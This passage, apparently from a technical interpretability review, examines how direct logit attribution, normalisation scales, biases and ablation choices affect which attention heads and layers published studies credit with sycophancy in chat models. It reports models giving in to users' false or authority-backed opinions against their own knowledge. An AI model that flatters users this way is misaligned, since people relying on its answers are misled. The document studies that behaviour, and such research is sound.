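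The cleanest evidence comes from Pythia-160M. Each of its layers runs the attention heads and MLP in parallel, so a change in a last-layer head affects the logits only through the final norm and the unembedding. Zeroing the output of one such head sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's DLA was positive. M's change of sign in the four-dimensional example therefore also happens in a trained language model.

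Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the norm repairs around 30% of a head's direct contribution. This estimate covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributes most, and the researchers limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. Without these steps, layer averages reached thousands of per cent in both directions, because many heads contribute almost nothing on most tokens. The researchers also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, although they calculated it as a share of the head's direct contribution. They recommend treating it as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

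In more recent experiments, the norm played a smaller role. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the margin between the two verdicts. When they weakened the signal in those neurons, many later components that had opposed the verdict opposed it less, and some began to support it. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

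This setting is closer to sycophancy than next-token prediction is, since it involves chat models and a margin between two kinds of answer. We would also expect a smaller share from the relation, because the first term in Rushing and Nanda's formula is proportional to the output, and a margin is often smaller than a single logit. But the two percentages have different denominators and come from different interventions, so we can't subtract one from the other or conclude that the earlier estimate was wrong.

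Ahmad and colleagues also argue that most apparent repair comes from behaviour already present in the intact model, not from a backup that switches on when a component is removed. A later component that always pushes against the verdict in proportion to the signal will push less when the signal weakens, which looks like compensation. Of 81 downstream components they tested, 68 responded linearly to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it.

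*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the heads GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with "Mary". Removing the three main heads that copy the correct name changed the margin between the names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight known backup heads made up much of the loss. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The researchers froze the norms during the removal to test whether rescaling could explain why the backups became more important. The backup signal became clearer, so the norm can't be the main source of the repair in this case.

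### What to put in the component's place

So far, removal has meant replacing a component's output with zeros. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares this with several alternatives. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation substitutes its output on an unrelated prompt. Counterfactual ablation substitutes its output on a matched prompt that lacks the feature of interest. In a study of sycophancy, the matched prompt could be the same question without the user's opinion.

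The exact relation covers all of these. If r replaces c, we replace DLA(c) with DLA(c − r) and use the scale recomputed after the replacement. Likewise, the answer flips when DLA(c − r) exceeds L.

The previous section's pair of runs shows how much the choice of replacement matters. Without the user's opinion, head A writes nothing, head B writes (−10, 0, 0, 0), and M and E are unchanged. The following table gives the drop in L when each component's output in the opinion run is replaced on its own. The mean is the component's average output over the two runs.

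| Component | Replaced by zero | Replaced by the mean | Replaced by the run without the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.57 | 1.53 | 3.57 |
| Head B | −1.07 | 3.57 | 8.43 |
| Embedding E | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Late MLP M | −3.49 | 0 | 0 |

Head B appears to oppose the sycophantic answer under zero ablation, but it has the largest effect in favour of that answer under the other two ablation methods. Zero ablation measures the effect of removing the weak push that head B still gives towards the correct answer in the opinion run. Counterfactual ablation restores the push that the opinion removed, which is enough to flip the answer because DLA(c − r) is 8 and L is 6.

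M has the largest negative score under zero ablation. It has no effect under the other ablations because its output doesn't depend on the opinion. Counterfactual ablation is therefore best suited to explaining why the model changed its answer.

Zero ablation also tends to disturb the scale more. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. They found that zero ablation reduced the scale on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Mean ablation probably reduced it more often than resample ablation because averaging cancels whatever varies between prompts, leaving a shorter vector than a real prompt would produce. For another head, in GPT-2 Small, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

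Ahmad and colleagues put the different methods on a single axis. For a pair of prompts, they assign +1 to a neuron's activation on the current prompt, −1 to its activation on the partner prompt, and 0 to the midpoint. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 when the user states a false belief and 4 when the user states none. The midpoint is 7, so setting the activation to zero puts it at −2.33 on the axis for the first prompt, well beyond a full reversal at −1. On the second prompt, the same intervention puts it at +2.33, which exaggerates the absence of an opinion instead of removing it.

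Mean ablation is similarly ambiguous, because the result depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over equal numbers of prompts with and without the opinion would give 7, the midpoint. Averaging over only the prompts with the opinion would give a value close to 10, which would leave most of the opinion's influence in place. Studies that report mean ablation of sycophancy components need to specify which prompts they averaged.

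Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the norm during it. If only the final norm can respond to the ablation, freezing it gives the same result as DLA. The effects of freezing a norm inside the network are harder to predict. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports zeroing a few selected coordinates at the inputs to some layers, with and without letting the norm there adjust. In a 340-million-parameter model, zeroing cut the average score on four tasks from 28.9% to 4.5%, but only to 15.2% with the scale frozen. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing the scale made the damage worse on three of the four tasks. Freezing a norm can separate the effect of rescaling from other effects, but it doesn't reliably reduce the damage from an intervention.

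## Biases, embeddings and comparisons between prompts

A complete split of L includes terms that no head or MLP computes from the prompt. Biases are the same vectors on every run, and the token embedding depends only on the last token. How these terms are assigned can change which component ranks first. Comparing the prompt that states the false belief with a neutral prompt removes most of this problem, but not all of it, because the final norm usually scales the two prompts differently.

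### Which terms are constant

Attention and MLP layers can each add an output bias to the stream. Each head's value bias also adds a fixed vector, because attention weights sum to 1. So does the β of the LayerNorms inside the network, since it passes through the value vectors. Folding can therefore create value biases in a model that had none, and TransformerLens gives GPT-Neo as an example.

These biases are all part of x, so the final norm divides them by σ. The norm adds its own bias, β, after that division, which adds the constant k to the difference between the two answers' logits.

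| Model | Final β | Value biases | Attention-output biases | MLP biases | Position embedding in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen2.5 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-OSS | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most recent models don't use biases. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d* (2026) explains that GPT-2 had query, key and value biases but that people later found they didn't help. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, still has them. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the stream, whereas the other models in the table rotate the queries and keys inside the attention layers, which adds nothing to x.

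GPT-OSS is also an exception to the rule that value biases are constant. Each of its heads can assign part of its attention to a "sink", a learned number that takes up attention without supplying a value vector, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. If a head gives the sink 20% of its attention on a neutral prompt and 60% when the user states a belief, its value bias contributes half as much in the second case. This change comes from the head's own attention, so the bias should stay in the head's score. The MLP biases of GPT-OSS vary too, because each expert has its own and the model chooses experts separately for each token.

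All three models in the Helium experiment have no learned biases, so the last token's embedding is their only strictly constant term. They can still have constant preferences.

### Word frequency and standing preferences

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied what the final β does in GPT-2 and in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 text sequences, with and without β, and compared the averages with how often each word occurs in the training data. The table gives the KL divergence between the average predictions and the word frequencies, which is zero when they match and increases the more they differ.

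| Model | With β | Without β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The effect of β is largely to raise the logits of common words. In GPT-2 Small, the amount that β adds to a word's logit had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. Without β, the models gave too much probability to rare words and too little to common ones.

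For a multiple-choice question, this bonus could favour option A, because the token "A" is also a common English word and β adds the same bonus for both uses. It is less clear that β would favour "Yes" over "No", since "no" has many uses besides answering questions. Further training can change the bonus. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on machine-learning abstracts, the correlation between the bonus and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Chat training on replies that often open with "Yes" could plausibly have a similar effect.

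A standing preference of this kind can look like agreement with the user. Suppose that "Yes" is the sycophantic answer and that three things determine L:

| Source | No belief stated | False belief stated |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows about the question | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Standing preference for "Yes" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Response to the user's belief | 0 | 0.8 |
| L | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The model answers correctly until the user states the belief, so this answer is sycophantic. Splitting L on the second prompt gives the standing preference nearly twice the score of the response to the user. But the preference was already there before the user stated the belief. It explains why a small shift was enough to change the answer, but the response to the belief caused that shift.

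Deleting β barely changed how closely the predictions of GPT-2 Large and XL matched word frequencies, so these larger models must store most of the frequency information elsewhere. Models with RMSNorm have no β, so their constant preferences for certain tokens must come from the embedding or from heads and MLP layers that write almost the same thing on every prompt.

*understanding counterbalancing subtractions* gives an example of such a shared vector in GPT-2 XL. The post averages the activations at an intermediate layer over texts about fantasy, science fiction and sport, and reads each average as a list of tokens. All three lists begin with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". Subtracting the centre that the topics share reveals differences that the large common part had hidden, and the top tokens become "Elven", "cosmic" and "swirling". Some of this common part may come from GPT-2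 XL's biases, but a researcher who only looked for parameters labelled "bias" could miss the rest.

We can estimate the model's total preference for a letter without finding where it comes from. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 when its letter is D and by 3 when the researcher swaps its letter with B. If knowledge and letter preference simply add, the model's knowledge contributes 4 and its preference for D over B contributes 1. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model followed every such swap, so in those questions the preference was always smaller than the knowledge.

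Their screening doesn't remove the preference, though. When several wrong options could flip the answer to a question, they chose the one with the largest lead over the correct answer after the user had endorsed it. This gives options with favoured letters an advantage, so the user's answers in the final dataset may lean towards those letters even if the original questions were balanced. A ranking based only on the prompts with a false belief would count the effect of this imbalance as support for the user.

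### Where to put the constants

Researchers mainly account for the biases inside the residual stream in one of four ways. They list the biases separately, divide them equally among the components, credit each one to the layer that holds it, or leave them out. For example, a small model might have an embedding, one attention layer and two MLP layers, with all scores already divided by σ. The embedding scores 0.6. The attention layer scores 2.0 without its bias, which adds 0.2. The first MLP scores 1.2 without its bias, which adds 1.7. The second MLP scores −0.4 without its bias, which adds 0.5.

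| Component | Separate line | Equal shares | Credit to the holder | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| First MLP | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Second MLP | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Embedding | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Biases | 2.4 | | | |
| Sum | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

The attention layer has the highest score under three of the rules, but the first MLP has the highest if each layer's bias is counted towards its own score. Most of that MLP's score of 2.9 would be the same for any question and any user.

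Giving every component an equal share of the constant, here 0.6, leaves their order unchanged but can still mislead. The second MLP now appears to support the user's answer, although everything it computed from the prompt opposed it. Adding 0.6 to each component could also change a ranking by absolute value. The size of a share depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the list contains 32 heads per attention layer and one entry per MLP layer, each attention layer receives 32 times as much of the constant in total as an MLP layer.

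Elhage and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, left biases out of their framework partly because in attention-only models they mostly act as biases on the logits. This simplification depends on another one in the framework, which is to ignore layer normalisation. A bias in the residual stream adds a fixed amount to each logit if there is no final norm, but with a final norm it adds a fixed projection divided by σ, which varies from prompt to prompt. Leaving biases out doesn't change the order of the other components, but it removes the check that the scores add up to L.

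Two earlier decompositions gave the biases a separate line. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022) splits BERT's output vectors into terms for the input, the attention layers, the MLP layers and the biases. It measures a term's importance by its share of the whole vector's squared length, which is also the share that determines the correction in a linearised score. The bias term made up as much as 23% of the output and was the largest of the four at layer 11. This figure doesn't carry over to the models in the Helium experiment because, unlike them, BERT normalises after every layer, but it shows that biases can be too large to ignore. If a bias line had a 23% share in a model with an L of 6, linearising would lower that line's score by about 1.4.

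Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, instead divided the output among the words of the prompt. They kept the biases separate because they are hard to assign to any one word. Their bias term also includes whatever later layers compute from earlier biases, which depends on the attention weights and on which neurons are active, so the term can change with the prompt. A bias line in DLA contains only the bias vectors, so its projection on a given answer direction is the same for every prompt.

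TransformerLens uses different rules in different functions, all of which TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* documents:

| Function | Where the attention biases go | Where the MLP biases go |
|---|---|---|
| decompose_resid | Into each attention layer's score | Into each MLP layer's score |
| stack_head_results, with a remainder | Into the remainder | Into the remainder |
| get_full_resid_decomposition, one entry per MLP layer | Onto a separate line | Into each MLP layer's score |
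| get_full_resid_decomposition, one entry per neuron | Onto a separate line | Onto a separate line |

The third row makes it hard to compare heads with MLP layers in GPT-2, because the MLP scores include biases and the head scores don't. TransformerLens computes the separate line with the function `accumulated_bias`, which can include or exclude the MLP biases. A researcher can use it to put both the attention and MLP biases on the separate line, then subtract each MLP layer's own bias from its score.

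None of these functions includes k, the contribution of the final β, because logit_attrs doesn't add the unembedding's output bias. In GPT-2, the scores therefore add up to L, which differs from the model's actual logit difference by k. This gap should be the same on every prompt for a given pair of answer tokens, so if it varies, something else is missing.

Reporting learned biases on a separate line is the best default. The total stays intact, and no component is credited with something it would have written anyway. But the line would be empty for a Llama or Gemma model, which has no learned biases, and any standing preference would remain in the scores of the heads and MLP layers.

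### The last token's embedding

The token embedding in DLA is that of the prompt's last token, so its score measures how much that token alone favours one answer over the other.

Some models use one matrix for embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 are examples of these tied models, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B have two separate matrices. Suppose a tied model's prompt ends with the user's answer, B. Leaving γ aside, the embedding's projection on the answer direction is

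w_B·(w_B − w_D) = |w_B|² − w_B·w_D

where w_B and w_D are the two answers' rows. If the rows have the same length but different directions, this is always positive. A prompt that breaks off right after the user's suggestion would thus favour that suggestion through the embedding alone, without any component having processed the user's belief. In an untied model, the projection could have either sign.

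Gemma models also multiply the embedding by the square root of the stream's dimension before the first layer. For the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 3,584 dimensions, that factor is about 60. A script that reads the raw embedding row from the weights file will understate this component by that factor, so recording the vector that enters the stream is safer.

The embedding is easier to handle if every prompt ends in the same token, because its vector is then constant and its projection is constant for a fixed pair of answers. Chen and colleagues end both versions of each question with "I believe the answer is (", so the embedding of the bracket is the same whether or not the user states a belief. It may still add another slight standing preference for some letters over others.

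In GPT-2, adding a sentence with the user's opinion lengthens the prompt and so changes the last token's position embedding, even if the token itself is the same. Researchers can avoid this by adding an equally long sentence without an opinion to the neutral prompt. The other models in the table don't have this problem, although a longer prompt can still affect what their heads do.

### Subtracting a neutral prompt

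The usual remedy for constants is to run the model twice, with and without the false belief, and subtract each component's score in the neutral run from its score in the other. Let the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the runs with and without the belief, and let p be a component's projection u·c. The change in its DLA is

p₁/σ₁ − p₀/σ₀

A component that writes the same vector in both runs has p₁ = p₀, but its change is zero only if the scales match. Suppose the projection is 10, σ₁ is 5 and σ₀ is 4. The component scores 2.0 with the belief and 2.5 without it, so its change is −0.5, which looks like a move away from the user's answer even though the component's output is the same.

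The final β's contribution k always cancels exactly, but biases inside the stream and the token embedding cancel only when σ₁ = σ₀.

We can separate the two causes of a change by using the identity

a₁b₁ − a₀b₀ = (a₁ − a₀) × (b₁ + b₀)/2 + (a₁ + a₀)/2 × (b₁ − b₀)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, since the mixed terms cancel. With p for a and 1/σ for b, it gives

write change = (p₁ − p₀) × ½(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₀)

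scale change = ½(p₁ + p₀) × (1/σ₁ − 1/σ₀)

If a component's projection is constant, its write change is zero, whatever the scales. The scale change is how much the component's score would change if its projection stayed at its average and only σ changed. The write change and the scale change add up exactly to the change in DLA.

With the same scales as before, consider a model with four components:

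| Component | p₀ | p₁ | Change in DLA | Write change | Scale change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head J, which retrieves the answer | −6 | 16 | 4.70 | 4.95 | −0.25 |
| MLP N, which always favours the correct answer | −20 | −20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Head H, which responds to the belief | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Embedding | 10 | 10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Sum | −16 | 10 | 6.00 | 5.85 | 0.15 |

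The user's belief flips the answer, raising L from −4 to 2. In the plain difference of scores, MLP N contributes more to the flip than head H. But N wrote the same vector in both runs, and that vector lowered L each time. It lowered L by less in the second run because the normalisation scale was larger. When components are compared by write change, H ranks second and N scores zero.

The last column adds up to only 0.15, although N's entry is 1.00. This is typical of prompts that flip the answer. The total is

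½(u·x₁ + u·x₀) × (1/σ₁ − 1/σ₀)

and a flip means that u·x₁ and u·x₀ have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. A small total therefore doesn't show that the plain differences are safe to rank. The errors in the individual scores can be large and still cancel in the sum.

The simplest way to report the result is to list each component's write change and add one line for the scale, here 0.15. The list then sums to the full change in L, which is 6, without attributing the change in σ to individual components.

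Dividing both runs' projections by a common scale s, where 1/s is the average of 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, reproduces the write changes and so gives the same ranking. For scales of 5 and 4, s is about 4.44 and the scores sum to 5.85, so a study that uses a common scale should mention the missing 0.15.

The split is exact but not unique. Dividing every change in projection by σ₁ makes the scale line 0.8, while dividing by σ₀ makes it −0.5. The symmetric version averages the two. Even the sign of the scale line can therefore depend on the convention, so we shouldn't read much into it when the model's answer flips. For a single pair of prompts, the order of the write changes is the same under every convention, because each one multiplies them all by a shared factor. That factor differs between pairs, so the earlier caution about averaging scores across prompts applies.

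The importance of these effects depends on how much σ changes between runs. A constant term's spurious change is its score in the neutral run multiplied by (σ₀/σ₁ − 1). If the belief raises σ by 1%, a term that scores 3 in the neutral run changes by about −0.03. That is negligible next to a head that changes by 0.5, but it could be larger than the real changes of many of the thousand or so heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Large MLP outputs that stay steady between runs are the most likely to be misranked. Recording σ for both runs requires no extra computation, because DLA already uses both values.

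Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output, so a head's contribution to the stream can change even when its raw output stays the same. The same split works if we replace σ with the product of the block's scale and σ, and include the block's normalisation weights in the projection. But the block's scale is different for every layer, so each layer needs its own scale line, and the write changes of heads in different layers no longer share a factor.

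A component can also influence the answer by changing σ, as the entropy neurons do. Such a component would have a write change close to zero, and its effect would be part of the scale line. The split doesn't show which component changed σ. To find out, a researcher would have to replace each component's output with its neutral version and recompute the norm.

### What to use as the neutral prompt

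Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, so the choice of neutral prompt determines what remains. Chen and colleagues' neutral prompt contains the same question and options but no opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two prompts that both contain an opinion. In each, the user says they believe a particular name is the answer to a trivia question, then asks "Am I correct?" The name is wrong in one prompt and right in the other.

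These designs can pick out different components. Suppose a yes/no question has three versions, where the one without a belief simply asks whether the false answer is right. With equal scales, three components might contribute the following to "Yes" over "No":

| Component | False belief | No belief | True belief | False minus none | False minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports any belief the user states | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
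| Opposes false claims, whoever makes them | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Always favours "Yes" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Both comparisons remove the standing preference for "Yes". But subtracting the prompt without a belief isolates the component that makes the model give in to the user, while subtracting the prompt with a true belief cancels that component and isolates the one that detects the error. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the heads found by Pandey's design probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion. The objection is strong if the aim is to find what makes the model agree. But Pandey mainly asked whether the model registers that the user is wrong, and a true belief is a sensible control for that.

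Pandey also avoids the problem of unequal scales by subtracting before any division. The method averages each head's output over the prompts in each condition, subtracts one average from the other, which cancels constants exactly, and ranks heads by the length of the resulting vector. However, this length has no sign and doesn't depend on the answer direction, so a head can rank high because its output changed in ways that don't directly affect "Yes" or "No". Projecting the same difference onto u and dividing by a common scale would still cancel the constants and would relate the score to the answer.

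Chen and colleagues added a third prompt to separate a change of answer from the influence of an opinion. This prompt states no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model moves from D to B for a legitimate reason. They copied each head's output from the neutral run into the run with the opinion, and separately into the run with swapped letters, and measured how much this restored the original answer. For heads after layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effects in the two runs correlated at 0.85, which suggests that these heads select an answer whatever the reason for it. For earlier heads, the effects correlated at only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when the prompt stated an opinion.

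Head J in the four-component example would belong to the first group. Its write changes by far the most, but it might change just as much if someone relabelled the options. Subtracting a neutral prompt removes what is constant but leaves every component that helps to produce a different letter.

The two prompts also have to end in the same token. Pandey warns that some chat tokenisers merge adjacent whitespace into one token, which can silently shift the position where a script takes its measurements. If this happens in only one prompt, the last tokens differ and their embeddings no longer cancel, even at equal scales. Comparing the last few token IDs of each pair before running the model will catch this.

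## What published rankings of sycophancy components rest on

Most studies that trace sycophancy to particular heads or layers choose them without DLA. They rank heads by how much their output changes, by how well a classifier can detect sycophancy in that output, or by what happens to the answer when researchers replace or remove it. The treatment of the final norm matters little for some of these measures, but it matters a lot for the logit-lens curves that several papers use to locate the layer where a model's answer becomes sycophantic. None of the seven studies below compares two treatments on the same sycophancy data, and there seems to be no published comparison elsewhere. We therefore have to infer from the algebra and the reported numbers what a different treatment could change.

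Pandey studies users who state a false belief, as do Chen and colleagues. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does too, giving seven models exam questions along with a randomly chosen wrong opinion. The models agreed with that opinion 63.7% of the time on average. (This is not the team that studied "Mary" in GPT-2.) Other papers study different kinds of pressure. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses passages that argue for a wrong option, and *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) attributes a wrong hint to medical students or doctors. The personas in *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examines dialogues in which a model abandons its first answer after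 the user disagrees.

| Study | Models examined internally | Main measure | Treatment of the final norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | Twelve, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | Length of the change in a head's output | Not involved in the ranking; not stated for the logit lens |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Logit lens and patching, by layer | Applied at every layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Effect of patching a head | Recomputed when patching; not stated for the logit lens |
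| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 | Effect of patching a head or MLP | Recomputed when patching |
| Joswin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B | Logit lens and probes, by layer | Not stated |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Change in the output when a head is removed | Recomputed on removal; not stated for the logit lens |
| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* | Gemma 3 | Accuracy of a probe on a head | Not involved |

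### Rankings that bypass the unembedding

Pandey calls the length of the change in a head's output a form of direct logit attribution (DLA), but a ranking by that length doesn't depend on how the final normalisation layer is treated.

The main claim is that the heads that change most between a wrong and a right belief are largely the same ones that change most between false and true statements with no user involved. Each list of heads contains roughly the square root of the model's total, such as 32 out of 1,024. Across the twelve models, the two lists share between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

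A highly ranked head can either increase or reduce agreement with the user. In Gemma-2-2B, setting the shared heads' output to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements only rose from 69% to 70%. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. The top heads therefore reduce agreement in Gemma and increase it in Qwen. Direct logit attribution (DLA) would give each head a sign, but only for its direct effect on the logits.

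Pandey also compared the ranking with activation patching in three models. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so either measure accounts for at most about 37% of the variation in the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main claim that the two tasks use mostly the same heads depends on the measure. The tasks share 21 of their top 32 heads when heads are ranked by length, but only 3 of their top 15 when they are ranked by patching. That is still more than the 0.2 or so expected by chance, but it doesn't suggest that the tasks use mostly the same heads.

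The ranking failed in Gemma-3-27B, where the outputs of heads in the first layer were about 100 times as large as those in other layers. These heads dominated the lists for both tasks. The two top-15 lists shared eight heads, yet the leading heads' outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions on the two tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06. Pandey called this an architectural artefact and excluded the model from the analysis of individual heads.

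The likely cause is Gemma 3's block norm rather than the final norm. Pandey's formula, like LOCOS's, measures each head before the block norm is applied. If the first layer's block norm divides by a correspondingly large scale, the heads in that layer contribute no more than other heads.

Leaving out the block scale inflates the overlap because it moves the same layers up both lists. Gemma 2 has these norms too, so its rankings could have the same problem in a milder form. But Pandey tested the overlap against a baseline that shuffles heads only within their own layer. The overlap remained well above chance in all eight models, including three Gemma 2 models. A factor shared by a whole layer can't produce that result. The order of heads from different layers is less certain, and recomputing each length after the block norm would settle that order.

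*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* ranks heads by probe accuracy, or how well a simple classifier can detect sycophancy from a head's output. This ranking doesn't involve the final norm either. In Gemma 3, the 32 heads with the highest accuracy attend mainly to the end of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement and the model's own "You are absolutely right". The 32 with the lowest accuracy attend more evenly. Some of the top heads may therefore keep the second answer consistent with an apology the model has already written. A probe also can't distinguish information the model uses from information that is merely present, so a causal claim would require an intervention.

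### What a falling logit-lens curve can mean

Pandey uses the logit lens to argue that smaller models first register the user's error and then override it. Pandey separates prompts on which the model agreed with the wrong belief from those on which it disagreed, then averages the log-odds between the two answer tokens in each group at each layer and subtracts one average from the other.

| Model | Largest gap between the groups | Where it occurs | Gap at the end |
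|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | Layer 19 of 26 | 8.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.60 | Layer 30 of 32 | 3.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | Last of 80 layers | 1.86 |

Pandey interprets the fall in the first two models as a late override, and its absence in Llama as a sign that larger models spread the override over many layers.

The paper describes projecting each layer's stream through the unembedding but doesn't mention the final norm. If the lens divided each stream by its own scale, the curve could fall without any component pushing towards the user's answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that all prompts have the same σ at a given layer. Two quite different explanations then give the same curve for Gemma-2-2B:

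| Explanation | Gap in projection, layer 19 | σ, layer 19 | Gap in projection, end | σ, end | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stream grows | 40 | 2 | 40 | 4.5 | 20 to 8.9 |
| Later components oppose the gap | 40 | 2 | 17.8 | 2 | 20 to 8.9 |

In the first case, the later layers add only vectors that are unrelated to the two answers. The scale would have to grow by about 12% per layer over the last seven layers. For Mistral, it would have to nearly double over the last two layers, which is a stronger assumption.

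It is not known whether this happened, but plotting the projection and the scale separately for each layer would be an easy way to check. A shrinking projection gap would support an override, and a flat gap with a rising scale would count against it. Dividing every layer by the final σ would also help, because each step of the curve would then equal the difference in that layer's DLA between the groups.

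If the lens didn't divide by a scale, growth in the residual stream couldn't lower the curve. A script that normalised only the last layer would create an artificial drop at that layer whenever the final σ was above 1. In Gemma 2, the cap on the logits could have a similar effect if the last point came from the model's actual output and the earlier points from uncapped projections.

Even a real fall in the projection gap wouldn't by itself show an override, because the curve compares two groups of prompts. Suppose positive values favour the correct answer, and the groups average +12 and −8 at layer 19, then +5 and −3.9 at the end. The gap shrinks from 20 to 8.9, but in the group where the model agreed with the user, the stream favours the user's answer at both points. An override would require that group's average to start positive and become negative. This sign change is a better test than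 the size of the gap, because dividing by a positive scale can't change the sign of a prompt's log-odds.

The three models in the size comparison also come from three different families, so differences in how their residual streams grow could produce the trend that Pandey attributes to size.

Wang and colleagues state that they apply the model's final norm at every layer. Their Decision Score then rescales the logits of the four options so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Any scale shared by the four logits cancels, so the score would be the same with the layer's own σ, the final σ or no division. Leaving out γ could still change the score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores with and without the user's opinion diverge between layers 16 and 19, and this result doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

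The paper also describes a second stage, in which a deeper change in the model's representations follows the shift in preference. This claim relies on the KL divergence between the lens's predictions with and without the opinion, which rises several layers later than the Decision Score shifts. Unlike the Decision Score, the KL divergence depends on the model's confidence. Suppose that only two tokens matter, and that the plain prompt favours one by a logit gap of z while the opinion prompt favours the other by the same amount. The Decision Scores are 1 and 0 for any positive z, but the KL divergence is

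z × tanh(z/2)

which is 0.02 when z is 0.2 and 3.9 when z is 4. A preference that keeps the same direction and becomes stronger would therefore show up first in the Decision Score and later in the KL divergence. The delay doesn't require a separate second stage.

Joswin and colleagues look for the first layer from which the hinted answer's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct answer's, and find it at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma 2 9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. Whether a layer meets this threshold also depends on confidence. If the two letters together hold only 4% of the probability at some layer, the difference between them can't reach 0.05, even if one letter's logit is much higher than the other's. Treating the scale differently could therefore change which layers they find. But Chen and colleagues' patching experiments independently support the results for Llama and Gemma,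 because the answer also first becomes readable at layers 17 and 28 in those experiments.

The claim by Joswin and colleagues that an authority's hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer is more doubtful. They trained probes to identify the correct letter from the residual stream when there was no hint, then applied them to prompts where a physician's hint had changed the model's answer. After the crossover layer, accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But without a hint, the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to write. The probes could have learned to predict the upcoming answer, and would then fail when the hint changed it, even if the correct answer were still present in the stream. A probe trained on the hinted prompts would be a fairer test. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons correctly about a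 diabetic patient's urine values but selects an option that contradicts its reasoning, so at least some of the knowledge survived.

Jain and colleagues report a much more extreme curve. They measure the KL divergence between the lens's predictions under each sycophantic persona and under a neutral one. For the persona that agrees out of warmth, the divergence rises from 0.01 at layer 18 to 18.64 at layer 33, then falls to 0.11 at layer 40. They interpret the peak as the point where the model's output becomes fixed.

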